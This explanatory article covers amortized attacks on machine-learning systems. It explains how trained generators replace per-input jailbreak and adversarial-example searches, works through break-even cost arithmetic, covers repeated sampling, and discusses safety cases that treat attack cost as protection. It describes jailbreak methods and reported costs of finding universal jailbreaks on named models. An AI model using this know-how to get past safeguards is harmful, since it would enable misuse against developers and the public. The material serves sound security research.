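# Amortized attacks and the cost of attack as a safety margin

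## Attacks on machine-learning systems and what they cost

People can deliberately cause failures in machine-learning systems that label photographs, screen files for malicious code or answer questions in ordinary language. The attacker usually begins by searching, changing an input and checking the system's response until something works, and must search again for the next input. In an amortized attack, the attacker does the searching once and trains a model, called a generator, that can then produce new attacks with little effort. How much this changes depends on how far the effort of searching was protecting anyone, and the "cost" of an attack has no single clear meaning here.

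### Images, chatbots and malware

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration of two pictures that look identical to the human eye. A classifier correctly names the panda in one but gives a different answer for the other. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their illustration an ostrich. Physical objects can be altered too, and black and white stickers on a road sign can be enough to make a sign classifier err.

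*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains that such small changes matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Changing one pixel by a tiny amount ε barely affects the sum. But if all n pixels change by ε, each in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. This increase can be large because a photograph has so many pixels. In one of the paper's demonstrations, the change to each pixel was no bigger than the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

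A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its safeguards should block. Safeguards here are any measures in or around the model that stop harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, having a separate classifier read the conversation, or banning the user's account. As a harmless example, if a school sets up an AI homework tutor never to give final answers, a pupil who gets them by claiming to be the teacher checking the answer key has jailbroken it.

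An evasive malware file is a malicious program that someone has altered until a detector scores it as harmless. The attacker has less room for changes than with images, because the program still has to run, and changing a single byte may stop it from starting. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, that methods built for images often yield unusable results under such constraints. Evasion is still possible, and their cases include a technique that worked generally against a commercial malware detector from the company Cylance. Researchers demonstrated the technique, and nobody reported criminals using it.

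### The attacker's problem as a search

All three attacks have the same mathematical form. Call the input x, the right answer y, the model f, and the change δ. The attacker may pick δ only from some set Δ of permitted changes, and wants to

maximize loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in Δ,

where the loss is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, states the attacker's task as a maximization of this kind. In Robey's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, Δ lets each pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. For a jailbreak, Δ holds the rewordings and additions that keep the request intact, and the "wrong" output is compliance. For malware, it holds the edits after which the program still does its work. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the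 problem the other way round, asking for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

No formula gives the best perturbation δ for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues called the exact solution hard in general and approximated it with a step-by-step numerical procedure. In their tests on handwritten digits, the network still got 51% right after they added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the result, while carefully chosen changes roughly a sixteenth that size brought its accuracy to zero. Damaging inputs exist near almost every image, but they sit in small pockets that random sampling seldom hits. The attacker therefore has to consult the model at each step to choose the next change, and since the useful direction depends on the input x, the work for one photograph mostly does not carry over to the next.

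One exception is the universal perturbation, a single change that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to. Another is the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which can sometimes replace the whole search with one calculation. It made a network err on 89.4% of altered digits, but the error rate fell to 17.9% after they trained the network on such examples. Attacks that need little computation can become much less effective against a hardened model, and a long search is most likely to be worthwhile there.

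Attacks on text need a heavier search because words can't be changed by small amounts, so the attacker has to swap whole pieces of text and test the result. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the computation needed for one well-known attack, which uses a language model's internals to guide the swaps and tests more than a hundred candidates at every step. Running it for up to ten steps on 200 harmful requests took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with an hour or less for two simpler attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), testing more candidates per step kept adding computation but brought smaller and smaller gains in success.

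### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly how each small change to an input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may be confidence scores or just labels. Many real cases lie in between. A label alone carries very little information, so an attacker who sees only labels needs many queries. The first attack to work from labels alone took over 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably, according to Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. When they ran five such attacks, stopping at a fixed size of change, the medians ranged from 328 to 9,731 queries per image. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need under 1,000.

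An attacker without white-box access to the target can also develop an attack on a different model and try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack is said to transfer. Success rates vary widely. When Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial digits made for one network to another, the error ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed jailbreaks on a small open language model and tried them on one sixteen times larger, where they succeeded on 15% of requests within ten attempts. That rate is low, but the attacker can do the searching on a model that is far cheaper to run, where the target's operator can't see it.

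An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Such attacks matter for judging almost any claim of robustness, because a defence can look sound against standard attacks and still fail against an adaptive one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of such failures, and Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences in a single 2020 paper.

### What a success rate leaves out

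Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs for which at least one allowed attempt succeeds. This rate means little without the number of attempts allowed. An attack that works 1% of the time on every input has a success rate of 1% with one attempt and about 63% with a hundred. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use rates based on different numbers of attempts, and liken this to comparing three-year survival under one drug with two-year survival under another. Studies also differ in how they judge success. Some check for certain words and others use a second language model, and either method can be wrong. Finally, a success rate for attacks built directly against a system measures something different from a rate for attacks transferred from another system.

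Even a properly matched success rate can hide how much effort an attack took. If a test allows ten attempts, an attack has a 100% success rate both against a model that complies at once and against one that complies only on the tenth attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues found a case close to this in the open language model Tulu 3, using a version that had not yet had its later training. Three attacks all succeeded on every request within ten attempts, but the most computationally demanding one needed 6.4 times as much computation as the least demanding to succeed on half the requests.

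### The currencies of cost

Computation is the tidiest unit for measuring an attacker's effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the floating-point operations, a computer's elementary arithmetic steps, used by everything an attack runs: the target model, any helper model that proposes changes, and the judge. The count does not depend on which chip runs the attack, and a factor specific to the hardware or the contract converts it into hours, energy or dollars. But it can miss work done before the attack. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack with zero operations, since the count begins after somebody else has found them. Counting only the operations a finished generator uses similarly leaves out the computation that went into building it.

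Black-box attackers have to query the model they are attacking, but queries are cheap. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that commercial machine-learning services typically charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. The defences it studied monitor queries for signs of an attack in progress. They increase the number of queries an attacker needs, in one case from about 900 to about 1,500, which adds less than a dollar to the cost of the attack. The largest increase in cost was about $18.

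A price list leaves out the risk of being caught. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a filter for banned images treats its visitors unequally: an innocent upload costs the sender next to nothing, while a flagged one can bring throttling or a closed account. They therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × cost of a flag).

In the attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues measured, at least half of the queries were flagged. One fairly economical attack needed 1,752 queries per image, 953 of them flagged. At $1.50 per thousand queries, that costs about $2.60, but on a platform that closes an account at the first flagged upload, the attacker would also lose 953 accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues then built stealthier versions, but the most extreme of these cut flagged queries by less than half and needed at least 350 times as many unflagged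 ones. They estimate that this is an improvement only if a flagged query costs the attacker about a thousand times as much as an unflagged one. Even their better results may not be good enough in practice, because the stealthier attacks still make a few hundred flagged queries, which is plenty to alert a defender, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024).

Dollars seem like a natural unit for comparing the costs of attacks, and the figures can be surprisingly low. Robey reports that PAIR, a jailbreak search in which one language model repeatedly rewords a request to another, took an average of 34 seconds and about $0.03. That figure is from 2024, applies to the models of that time, and covers only the queries, not the months researchers spent inventing the method.

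Skilled labour is the hardest cost to estimate, and it matters a good deal. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that, in the models that failed their tests, expert guidance turned up roughly ten times as many widely reusable jailbreaks as random search. Yet their dollar estimates, which differ more than a hundredfold between models, are for random search. Attackers may also get by with little expertise. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked uncertain. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of running any optimization.

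Attacks require different resources, such as computing time and accounts, and there is no single rate for converting one into another. A university group with idle processors and a fraudster with many stolen accounts could disagree about which of two attacks is easier, and both would be right.

### The cost margin

The cost margin is the gap between what a successful attack costs and what an attacker is willing to pay. If getting a file past a filter costs $500 and the attacker would pay $50 for it, the margin is $450 and the attacker has reason to go elsewhere. If the cost drops to $5, the margin is gone, even though the filter has not changed. The margin depends on the cost per success, not per attempt. If each attempt costs $1 and independently has a one in ten chance of working, a success costs $10 on average. Because attackers' budgets differ, the same defence can have a wide margin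 against a bored teenager and none against an intelligence service.

Classical computer security has long rated a system by its work factor, the computational effort a breach requires, and treated it as safe if a realistic opponent could not manage that effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues want the same standard for language models. They argue that attackers choose by return on investment, so a defence need not be unbreakable, and defenders should aim to raise the lowest cost of a successful attack until it deters attackers. But a measured cost reflects only the best attack tried so far. In 2025 work that Ehghaghi and colleagues cite, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, after the original tests had reported rates near zero. And if one search can produce thousands of attacks, the cost of that search is the wrong figure to compare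 with the attacker's budget.

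## How a trained generator replaces a search, and what happens to the cost

To amortize a cost is to spread it over many uses, as an accountant spreads the price of a machine over the years it will run. Amortized optimization does the same with computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from settings where somebody has to solve many similar problems of the form

find the y that minimizes f(y; x),

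where x describes the particular problem and f scores each candidate solution. A conventional solver starts afresh for every x. An amortized method trains a model that takes x and outputs a good y directly.

For an attacker, x is the photograph, request or file, y is the change to make, and f is low when the target's loss is high. A change that works on one photograph seldom works on another, but a rule for computing the change from the photograph may. The generator has to learn that rule, which it can do only if the solutions share some structure.

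A trained network can be thousands of times faster than a step-by-step solver. One of Amos's examples is the variational autoencoder, a model that compresses data such as images into short codes. A solver took 8 seconds to find the codes for a batch of 1,024 handwritten digits. A trained network predicted codes of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds, a speed-up that Amos puts at about 25,000-fold. In two tasks of steering a simulated humanoid, the speed-ups were about 1,000-fold and 700-fold.

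These figures cover only running the trained model. Amos warns that training it often takes more computation than solving the original problems would have. Amos says the method works best on a narrow class of problems and when the user can accept imperfect solutions. Attackers often can, since they may lose little from a failed attempt and can try again.

### Learning from solved examples or from the goal

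A model can learn to predict solutions in two ways. The first is imitation, in which somebody solves a collection of problems the slow way and then trains the model to match those answers. The second is to score the model's own proposals on the goal f and adjust the model until they score well, which requires no solved problems.

Imitation needs problems that have already been solved, and solving them may take a lot of computation. Amos points out that it also handles multiple solutions badly. If two different answers both work, a model trained to minimize its average distance from them may output a point in between that does not work. Training the model to output a range of candidates, each with some probability, reduces this problem. Imitation also treats all errors of the same size alike, although one may be harmless and another may ruin the solution.

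Learning from the goal avoids these problems but needs a great many evaluations of f, and usually some indication of which direction improves it. Training can also get stuck on mediocre solutions that no small adjustment improves. For an attacker, the fixed cost is mostly finished searches if the generator learns from solved examples, and mostly trial attacks during training if it learns from the goal.

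### The amortization gap

A prediction is usually somewhat worse than the answer a full search would have found. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) measured this loss, called the amortization gap, in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. In a variational autoencoder, the code for an image is a probability distribution. It can be wrong because the permitted family of distributions contains no perfect fit, or because the network fails to predict the best member of the family. Cremer and colleagues separated these two errors by also optimizing the code for each image individually and comparing the results.

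The amortization gap was largest on the hardest data. On handwritten digits, it made up 1.34 of the 2.77 nats of total error (a nat is a unit of log-probability), or about half. On pictures of clothing, it made up 4.22 of 7.28 nats, or 58%. On a simplified version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, it made up 37.47 of 52.22 nats, or 72%.

A larger network narrowed the gap, to 3.09 on the clothing pictures, but it fitted its training images too closely and did worse on new ones. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) narrowed the gap by letting the model revise its first prediction several times, based on how well each prediction scored. Each revision takes computation, so this method improves quality but loses some of the speed.

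In an attack, the gap means that a generator succeeds less often than a separate search for each input. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, found that searching separately for each photograph reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to zero, while two generators left it at 9% to 10%. On hardened classifiers, the difference was only about 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points.

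### The cost per input

Let F be the fixed cost of building the generator, m the marginal cost of one sample from it, k the number of samples the attacker draws for each input, and n the number of inputs the attacker uses it on. Then

cost per input = F/n + k × m.

If a search costs s per input, the generator is cheaper once n exceeds F / (s − k × m). If k × m is at least s, the generator is never cheaper.

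Suppose a search costs $10 per input, while a generator costs $5,000 to build and one cent per sample. An attacker who draws 20 samples per input spends 20 cents, saving $9.80 compared with a search. The generator therefore pays off from the 511th input (5,000 / 9.80 ≈ 510.2).

| Inputs attacked | Share of fixed cost | Sampling | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50.00 | $0.20 | $50.20 |
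| 511 | $9.78 | $0.20 | $9.98 |
| 10,000 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.005 | $0.20 | about $0.21 |

Building this generator is not worthwhile for an attacker with 100 targets. With a million targets, the fixed cost per target is negligible, and the attacker can reduce the total cost per target much further only by using cheaper samples or fewer of them.

If the attacker runs 400 searches to get examples for the generator to imitate, F is at least 400 × s, so the generator can't save anything overall before the 401st input. This limit doesn't apply if the 400 searches were worth doing anyway, or if somebody else has already done them. Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, trained a generator of jailbreak strings on 1,686 examples from a collection that other researchers had published, so they didn't need to run any searches for training examples.

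### Published break-even points

Few studies report both the compute used to train an attacker and the compute used for each attack. *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026) reports both for jailbreaks of models that read pictures as well as text. Training took the equivalent of 6.34 billion tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. The rival method, which runs a new search for each request, used 2.13 million tokens per request, and the trained attacker used about 710,000 fewer. Over 11,760 requests, the trained attacker's total, including training, was only 8.1% lower. It would break even at about 8,900 requests, which is the training total divided by the tokens saved per request. At 1,000 requests, it would have used more than three times as many tokens as the search.

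Each additional use of this attack still costs two-thirds as much as the search, so the saving can never exceed a third, however often the attack is used. A sample in the invented example costs a thousandth of a search, but samples from real generators may cost far more than that.

*TROJail* (2025) reports about 1,500 minutes of training on four graphics processors, or 100 processor-hours. Its generator then needed 6.5 queries per attack, counting queries to every model involved, against 27 to 29 for two methods that require no training. Spread over 10,000 attacks, the training adds 36 seconds of processor time per attack and saves at least 20 queries, which seems worthwhile. Over only 100 attacks, it adds an hour per attack for the same saving.

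How soon a generator saves time depends as much on how slow the search is as on how long the generator takes to train. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) measures this break-even point for attacks on detectors of AI-made pictures. Training took under 2.5 hours on average. The generator broke even after far fewer images against a complex detector than against a simple one, because each step of a search has to run the detector, and a complex detector is slow. A defender who slows down searches therefore also makes a generator worth training for fewer images.

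Many comparisons leave out the fixed cost. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) states that its times per prompt exclude one-time preparation and training, and the generation times in *SALSA* also exclude training. Such figures give k × m, which is close to the true cost per input only if n is very large.

### How a short useful life brings the cost back

The n in the formula counts only the uses a generator gets before a change in the defence stops it from working. Suppose the defender in the invented example makes a change that disables the generator after every 100 uses, and the attacker has to rebuild it from scratch each time. Each input then costs $50.20, however many the attacker produces in total, so searching is cheaper at $10. To keep generators more expensive than searching in this example, the defender has to disable each one within 510 uses.

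The interval between a defender's updates should be measured in uses of the generator, not in days. A weekly update is fast enough against an attacker who targets 50 inputs a week, but far too slow against one who targets a million.

Rebuilding the generator may also cost less than building it did. Suppose the attacker can repair it for $500 after each change and uses it 100 times between repairs. Once the original $5,000 has been spread over enough uses, each input costs about $5.20. The defender has then at best doubled the attacker's cost per input, compared with leaving the repaired generator alone for 200 uses. Rajput and Subramanyam expect that as safety training changes, people will periodically have to collect new examples and retrain a generator like theirs. That doesn't establish how much retraining costs compared with the first training, which could decide whether frequent updates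 are worth the trouble.

The trained attacker in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* has only a small advantage in total tokens, and that advantage depends on using it without retraining across seven combinations of targets and defences. If each combination had required a new training run of the same size, training would have used 44 billion tokens to save about 8.4 billion.

### Repeated sampling

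A generator's individual samples are often weak. Rajput and Subramanyam's succeeded on 5% of requests with one sample and 96% with a hundred, against a language model from 2023. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance that at least one sample succeeds is 64%, so the 20 samples in the invented example would fail on about a third of inputs. Because of these failures, the cost at a million uses is about $0.21 per input but $0.32 per success. If the $10 search always succeeds, the generator now breaks even at the 805th input.

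That calculation assumes that every input is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that half the inputs have a success probability of 0.1 and the other half have zero. The average for a single try is still 0.05, but twenty tries now succeed on only 44% of inputs. A hundred tries would succeed on more than 99% of inputs if all were equally vulnerable, but on only 50% here, and further sampling wouldn't raise that. The two cases are very different for a defender, but they have the same average single-try success rate.

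Real inputs seem to lie between the two, with a long tail of requests that are very hard but perhaps not impossible. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a tail affects repeated tries. For any single input, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.05, that chance halves about every 14 tries. But the average failure rate across inputs can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, because the easy inputs succeed early and the nearly impossible ones make up a growing share of the rest.

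Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then roughly proportional to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests are very hard to break. The forecast for N tries is the share unbroken after n tries multiplied by (n/N)^α. If 40% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000. Halving the unbroken share at this α takes nearly six times as many tries.

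The test used 159 harmful requests, three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini from 2025) and two automatic judges. From 100 tries per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points for a simpler method, which assumes that each request's true success rate equals the observed rate. This assumption fails for a request that succeeds on average once in 200 tries. It will probably show no success in 100 tries, so the simpler method treats it as unbreakable, although 1,000 tries would almost certainly break it.

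Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained generator called ADV-LLM did better on the first try than a crude attack that randomly altered the letters of the request. By the fifteenth try the crude attack was ahead, and after 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generator. This pattern would arise if the generator worked well on some requests and almost never on others. Another trained generator in the same test reached almost 100%, so the weakness is not general to trained generators.

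SABER cannot detect whether any requests are unbreakable, which is what a defender would most like to know. It uses a Beta distribution, which gives no request a success probability of exactly zero, so it always predicts that enough tries will break every request. It would predict this even if half of the requests were unbreakable, as in the invented case. Its good results up to 1,000 tries don't show that its forecasts are accurate at a million.

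Repeated sampling also produces many failed attempts, and m has to include their cost. Suppose each sample sent to the target in the invented example has a one in ten chance of losing an account worth $5. That adds 50 cents to the expected cost of a sample, so twenty samples now cost $10.20. If the attacker can run the $10 search privately on another model and send only the finished attack, the generator never pays off.

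### Dividing computation between search and sampling

Comparing a generator with a search makes sense only if the search is reasonably efficient, and many published searches are not. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat an attack as a budget to divide between two activities. The attacker can spend computation on improving the prompt, or on asking the target again and hoping for a different answer, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. (The repeated samples here are the target's answers to one prompt, whereas a generator supplies new prompts, but the arithmetic of repeated tries is the same.)

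Earlier search attacks typically used nearly all their computation to improve the prompt, then sampled a single answer. Beyer and colleagues found that one step of improvement took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as sampling one more answer, depending on the attack. Shifting some of the computation to sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total, or reached the same success rate with up to a hundred times less computation. They tested five attacks on four open models, all with under 10 billion parameters, so the gains may differ on the much larger models that companies deploy.

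Only one of the five attacks consistently improved the prompt by searching, and a second did so less consistently. The other three hardly improved it and may owe much of their success to the number of tries. Where the search helped, it mainly made refusals rarer and did little to make the answers that weren't refusals more harmful.

Sampling more answers weakened some defences more than others. With the strongest search, sampling fifty answers instead of one raised the success rate from 4% to 52% on a version of Llama 2 trained to recover after it has begun to comply. On a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, the rate rose only from 2% to 11%. Tests that sampled a single answer would have made the two models look about equally safe.

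A cheaper search weakens the case for building a generator. If better budgeting cut the $10 search in the invented example to $1, the generator would need 6,250 uses to break even instead of 511. If it cut the search to 10 cents, the generator would never pay off, because its twenty samples cost 20 cents per use. Part of the advantage that studies report for generators may therefore come from comparing them with wasteful searches. The defender faces a cheap attack either way.

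### A bound on what the generator loses

Can anyone guarantee in advance that a generator will be about as effective as the attacks it learned from? Rajput and Subramanyam offer a mathematical bound. For any source of attack strings, they define its success as the probability that a string drawn from it works on a randomly chosen request. They then prove that

|success of generator − success of training set| ≤ total variation distance between them.

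The total variation distance is half the sum, over all possible strings, of the absolute difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing that string. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have no string in common. Suppose the training set has four strings, each drawn a quarter of the time, and the generator produces three of those strings and one new one, also a quarter of the time each. The distance is 0.25. The three shared strings contribute equally to both success rates, so the rates differ by at most 25 percentage points. They differ by that much if the new string always works and the one it replaced never does, or the reverse.

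The bound is correct, but it is too loose to be useful for a generator that mostly produces new strings. The training set gives probability only to the 1,686 strings in it. If 95% of the generator's output is new, the total variation distance is at least 0.95, and the bound allows the two success rates to differ by 95 points. This is true however closely the new strings resemble the old ones, because total variation counts strings that differ by one character as entirely different.

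Rajput and Subramanyam present the bound as an intuition and do not measure the distance, but their results suggest that it is large. On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, a hundred samples from the generator succeeded on 45% of requests, while a hundred strings drawn from its training set succeeded on 32%. They attribute the difference to effective strings that the training set lacks. The bound weakens as the generator's output departs from its training set, so it is weakest for the generators that would be most useful to an attacker. It is strong only for a generator that mostly repeats its training set, which would be of little use to an attacker who already has that set.

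The bound also covers only a single draw, while the headline success rates allow a hundred. By the formula for repeated tries, a distance of 0.01 can grow to 0.63 over a hundred independent draws, so a guarantee within one percentage point becomes a guarantee within 63. A more useful bound would need a distance measure that treats similar strings as close, and evidence that similar strings work about equally well. Without such a bound, we have to test a generator to find out how much strength it keeps.

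## The view that costly attacks are real protection

Attacks on text already took a lot of compute before anyone designed defences to increase the amount needed. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a few simple defences, including a filter for unnatural-looking text and a step that rewords each request before the model reads it. Similar defences had a poor record against adaptive attacks on images. Jain and colleagues argued that language models were in a better position because the methods for searching through text were weak and took a lot of compute, which made adaptive attacks harder. They left open whether stronger search methods would end this advantage.

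In 2023, attacks were costly mostly because the tools were poor. Some researchers and companies now treat cost as something a developer can deliberately raise, measure and rely on. They don't expect to stop every attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full robustness to jailbreaks as probably impossible for any AI model. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute broke every frontier model they tried, although doing so had become much harder.

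Supporters of this view argue that most people who might misuse a model have little money, time or skill to spare, and that many would give up well before they ran out. Making an attack require far more than these people would put in therefore prevents the harm they would have done. Safe makers reason the same way. The American rating TL-30 means that testers with tools failed to get into the safe in 30 minutes of work, and nobody takes it to mean that they would have failed in a week.

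### From testers' hours to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The one in the paper is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. The attackers are novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

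The developer first measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests representing what an attacker would need, and a red team, people paid to attack the system, tries to get the model to answer them. Some are contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards, and others are members of the public who earn bounties. They can word the requests however they like and start with the easiest ones. A real attacker has less freedom, so evasion should take less time in the test than in practice. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards.

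Constant bans would slow the testers down and make the results erratic, so the developer lets them continue, tells them when they would have lost an account, and adds a penalty to their time. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The penalty corresponds to the cost of a flag in Debenedetti and colleagues' formula, measured here in hours.

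For each tester, the developer gets a curve relating the time spent on evasion to the number of requests answered. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves to get E(r), the total time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. E(r) is a probability distribution because some testers are faster than others.

To get from time to risk, specialists estimate how the chance of success grows with the time an attacker puts in, and how much time attackers are willing to put in. If an attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. The safeguards stretch this to r/Q + E(r) days, and the attacker's chance of success at the end is the same as it would have been after r/Q days without them. The risk per year is then

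risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds, and f(t) is the probability density of attackers' willingness to spend time t. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had released the assistant, and compares the difference with the threshold.

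A hypothetical example shows how delay reduces risk. Suppose 20 people a year make an attempt, each can use three answers a day, and an attempt has no chance of success before the 90th answer and a 10% chance after it. Without safeguards, 90 answers take 30 days. If half of the attackers would last that long, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1 a year. Now suppose evading the safeguards adds 60 days, and only one attacker in 20 would last all 90 days. Any attacker who persisted could still get all 90 answers, but the expected number of successes falls to 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year.

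The result depends heavily on how long people persist, and it's hard to see where good data on that would come from. Clymer and colleagues rely on surveys of specialists. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and recommend cautious estimates. But they also warn that too much caution would "cry wolf" and burden developers unnecessarily.

### A jailbreak that works as a function

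Clymer and colleagues also allow for an attack that removes nearly all of the delay, which they call a universal jailbreak. They define it as an "automatic function (or one which is trivial for a human to execute)" that turns a question into a new input, which the model then answers as if it had no safeguards. A fixed phrase that users paste in front of every question would fit this definition. So would a trained generator that writes a new prompt for each question, because the definition doesn't depend on how anyone made the function or what it cost.

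But the generator has to work well. A generator whose samples succeed 5% of the time is not a universal jailbreak by itself, but it could become one if a program kept drawing samples until one succeeded. The attacked model's answer must also be as good as an unprotected model's, which is a stricter standard than many published success rates use.

In the invented case, a universal jailbreak that takes no money or effort to obtain or use cuts the 60 days of evasion to almost zero, and the expected number of successes returns to one a year. Clymer and colleagues expect people to share such jailbreaks. After a release, far more people can look for jailbreaks than any developer could hire, and someone with no harmful intent may publish one that a novice then uses. The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.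 It keeps testing after the release, and its testers may search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets with as much money as a novice would have. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer improves the safeguards within a month or restricts access.

The developer also buys jailbreaks when their price falls below what a novice might pay. Clymer and colleagues don't discuss trained generators, but this means their method would detect one that somebody posted or put on sale, though it would be much less likely to detect one that a small group kept to itself.

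To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attempts take so long. They acknowledge that a month is arbitrary and would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try, which may be optimistic if it is widely publicized. If the number of attempts doubled in the invented case, the expected number of successes would be two a year, more than the one a year at the start.

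The developer also responds to shared jailbreaks by retraining the safeguards every 24 hours on every jailbreak it knows about. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that the developer catches immediately yields about three useful answers. The attacker in the hypothetical case would then need 30 jailbreaks, and the 60 days spent on evasion would average two days per jailbreak. A generator might produce all 30 in minutes. Daily retraining would stop the generator only if training on a few of its outputs also blocked the rest, and the generator would then be useful for about a day.

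Clymer and colleagues suggest a test that could help to settle this. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into many variants and gives these to different testers, to get a steadier estimate of how well retraining works when jailbreaks are rare. But the developer could run much the same test with a generator, which also produces variants.

### What the price of an attack has turned out to be

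The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares how long experts needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak on the newer model, several hours instead of minutes. Under Davies's definition, a universal jailbreak must get a user through a harmful process that needs many exchanges with the model, so an isolated lapse doesn't count.

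That is a large improvement, although it comes from only two models. But several more hours would hardly deter the novice in the safety case, who is prepared to spend more than two weeks on an attempt. If the newer model was well protected against novices, it was because novices lacked the experts' skill and would have needed much longer. An attacker who obtains a finished jailbreak or generator doesn't need that skill.

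The research nonprofit FAR.AI measured the cost of attack in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models under the same conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks. This standard is looser than that of Clymer and colleagues. The cost for each model is what an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

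Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. Finding an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

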